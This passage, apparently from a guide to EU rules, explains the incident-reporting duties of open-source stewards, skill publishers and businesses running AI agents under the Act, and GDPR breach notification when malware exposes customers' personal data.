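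The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organizations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. The OpenClaw Foundation may be one. A steward must report a severe incident that affects the systems it provides for development, such as a release workflow, but can't be fined for failing to report it. A volunteer who publishes a skill outside any commercial activity generally has no duty under the Act, and neither does someone who only runs an agent.

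If the malware exposed customers' personal data, a business that runs the agent may also have to notify the data protection authority under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. It generally has 72 hours to do so, unless the breach is unlikely to put those customers at risk. An agent's transcripts can contain a lot of personal data, so the business should check them before deciding that it has nothing to report.
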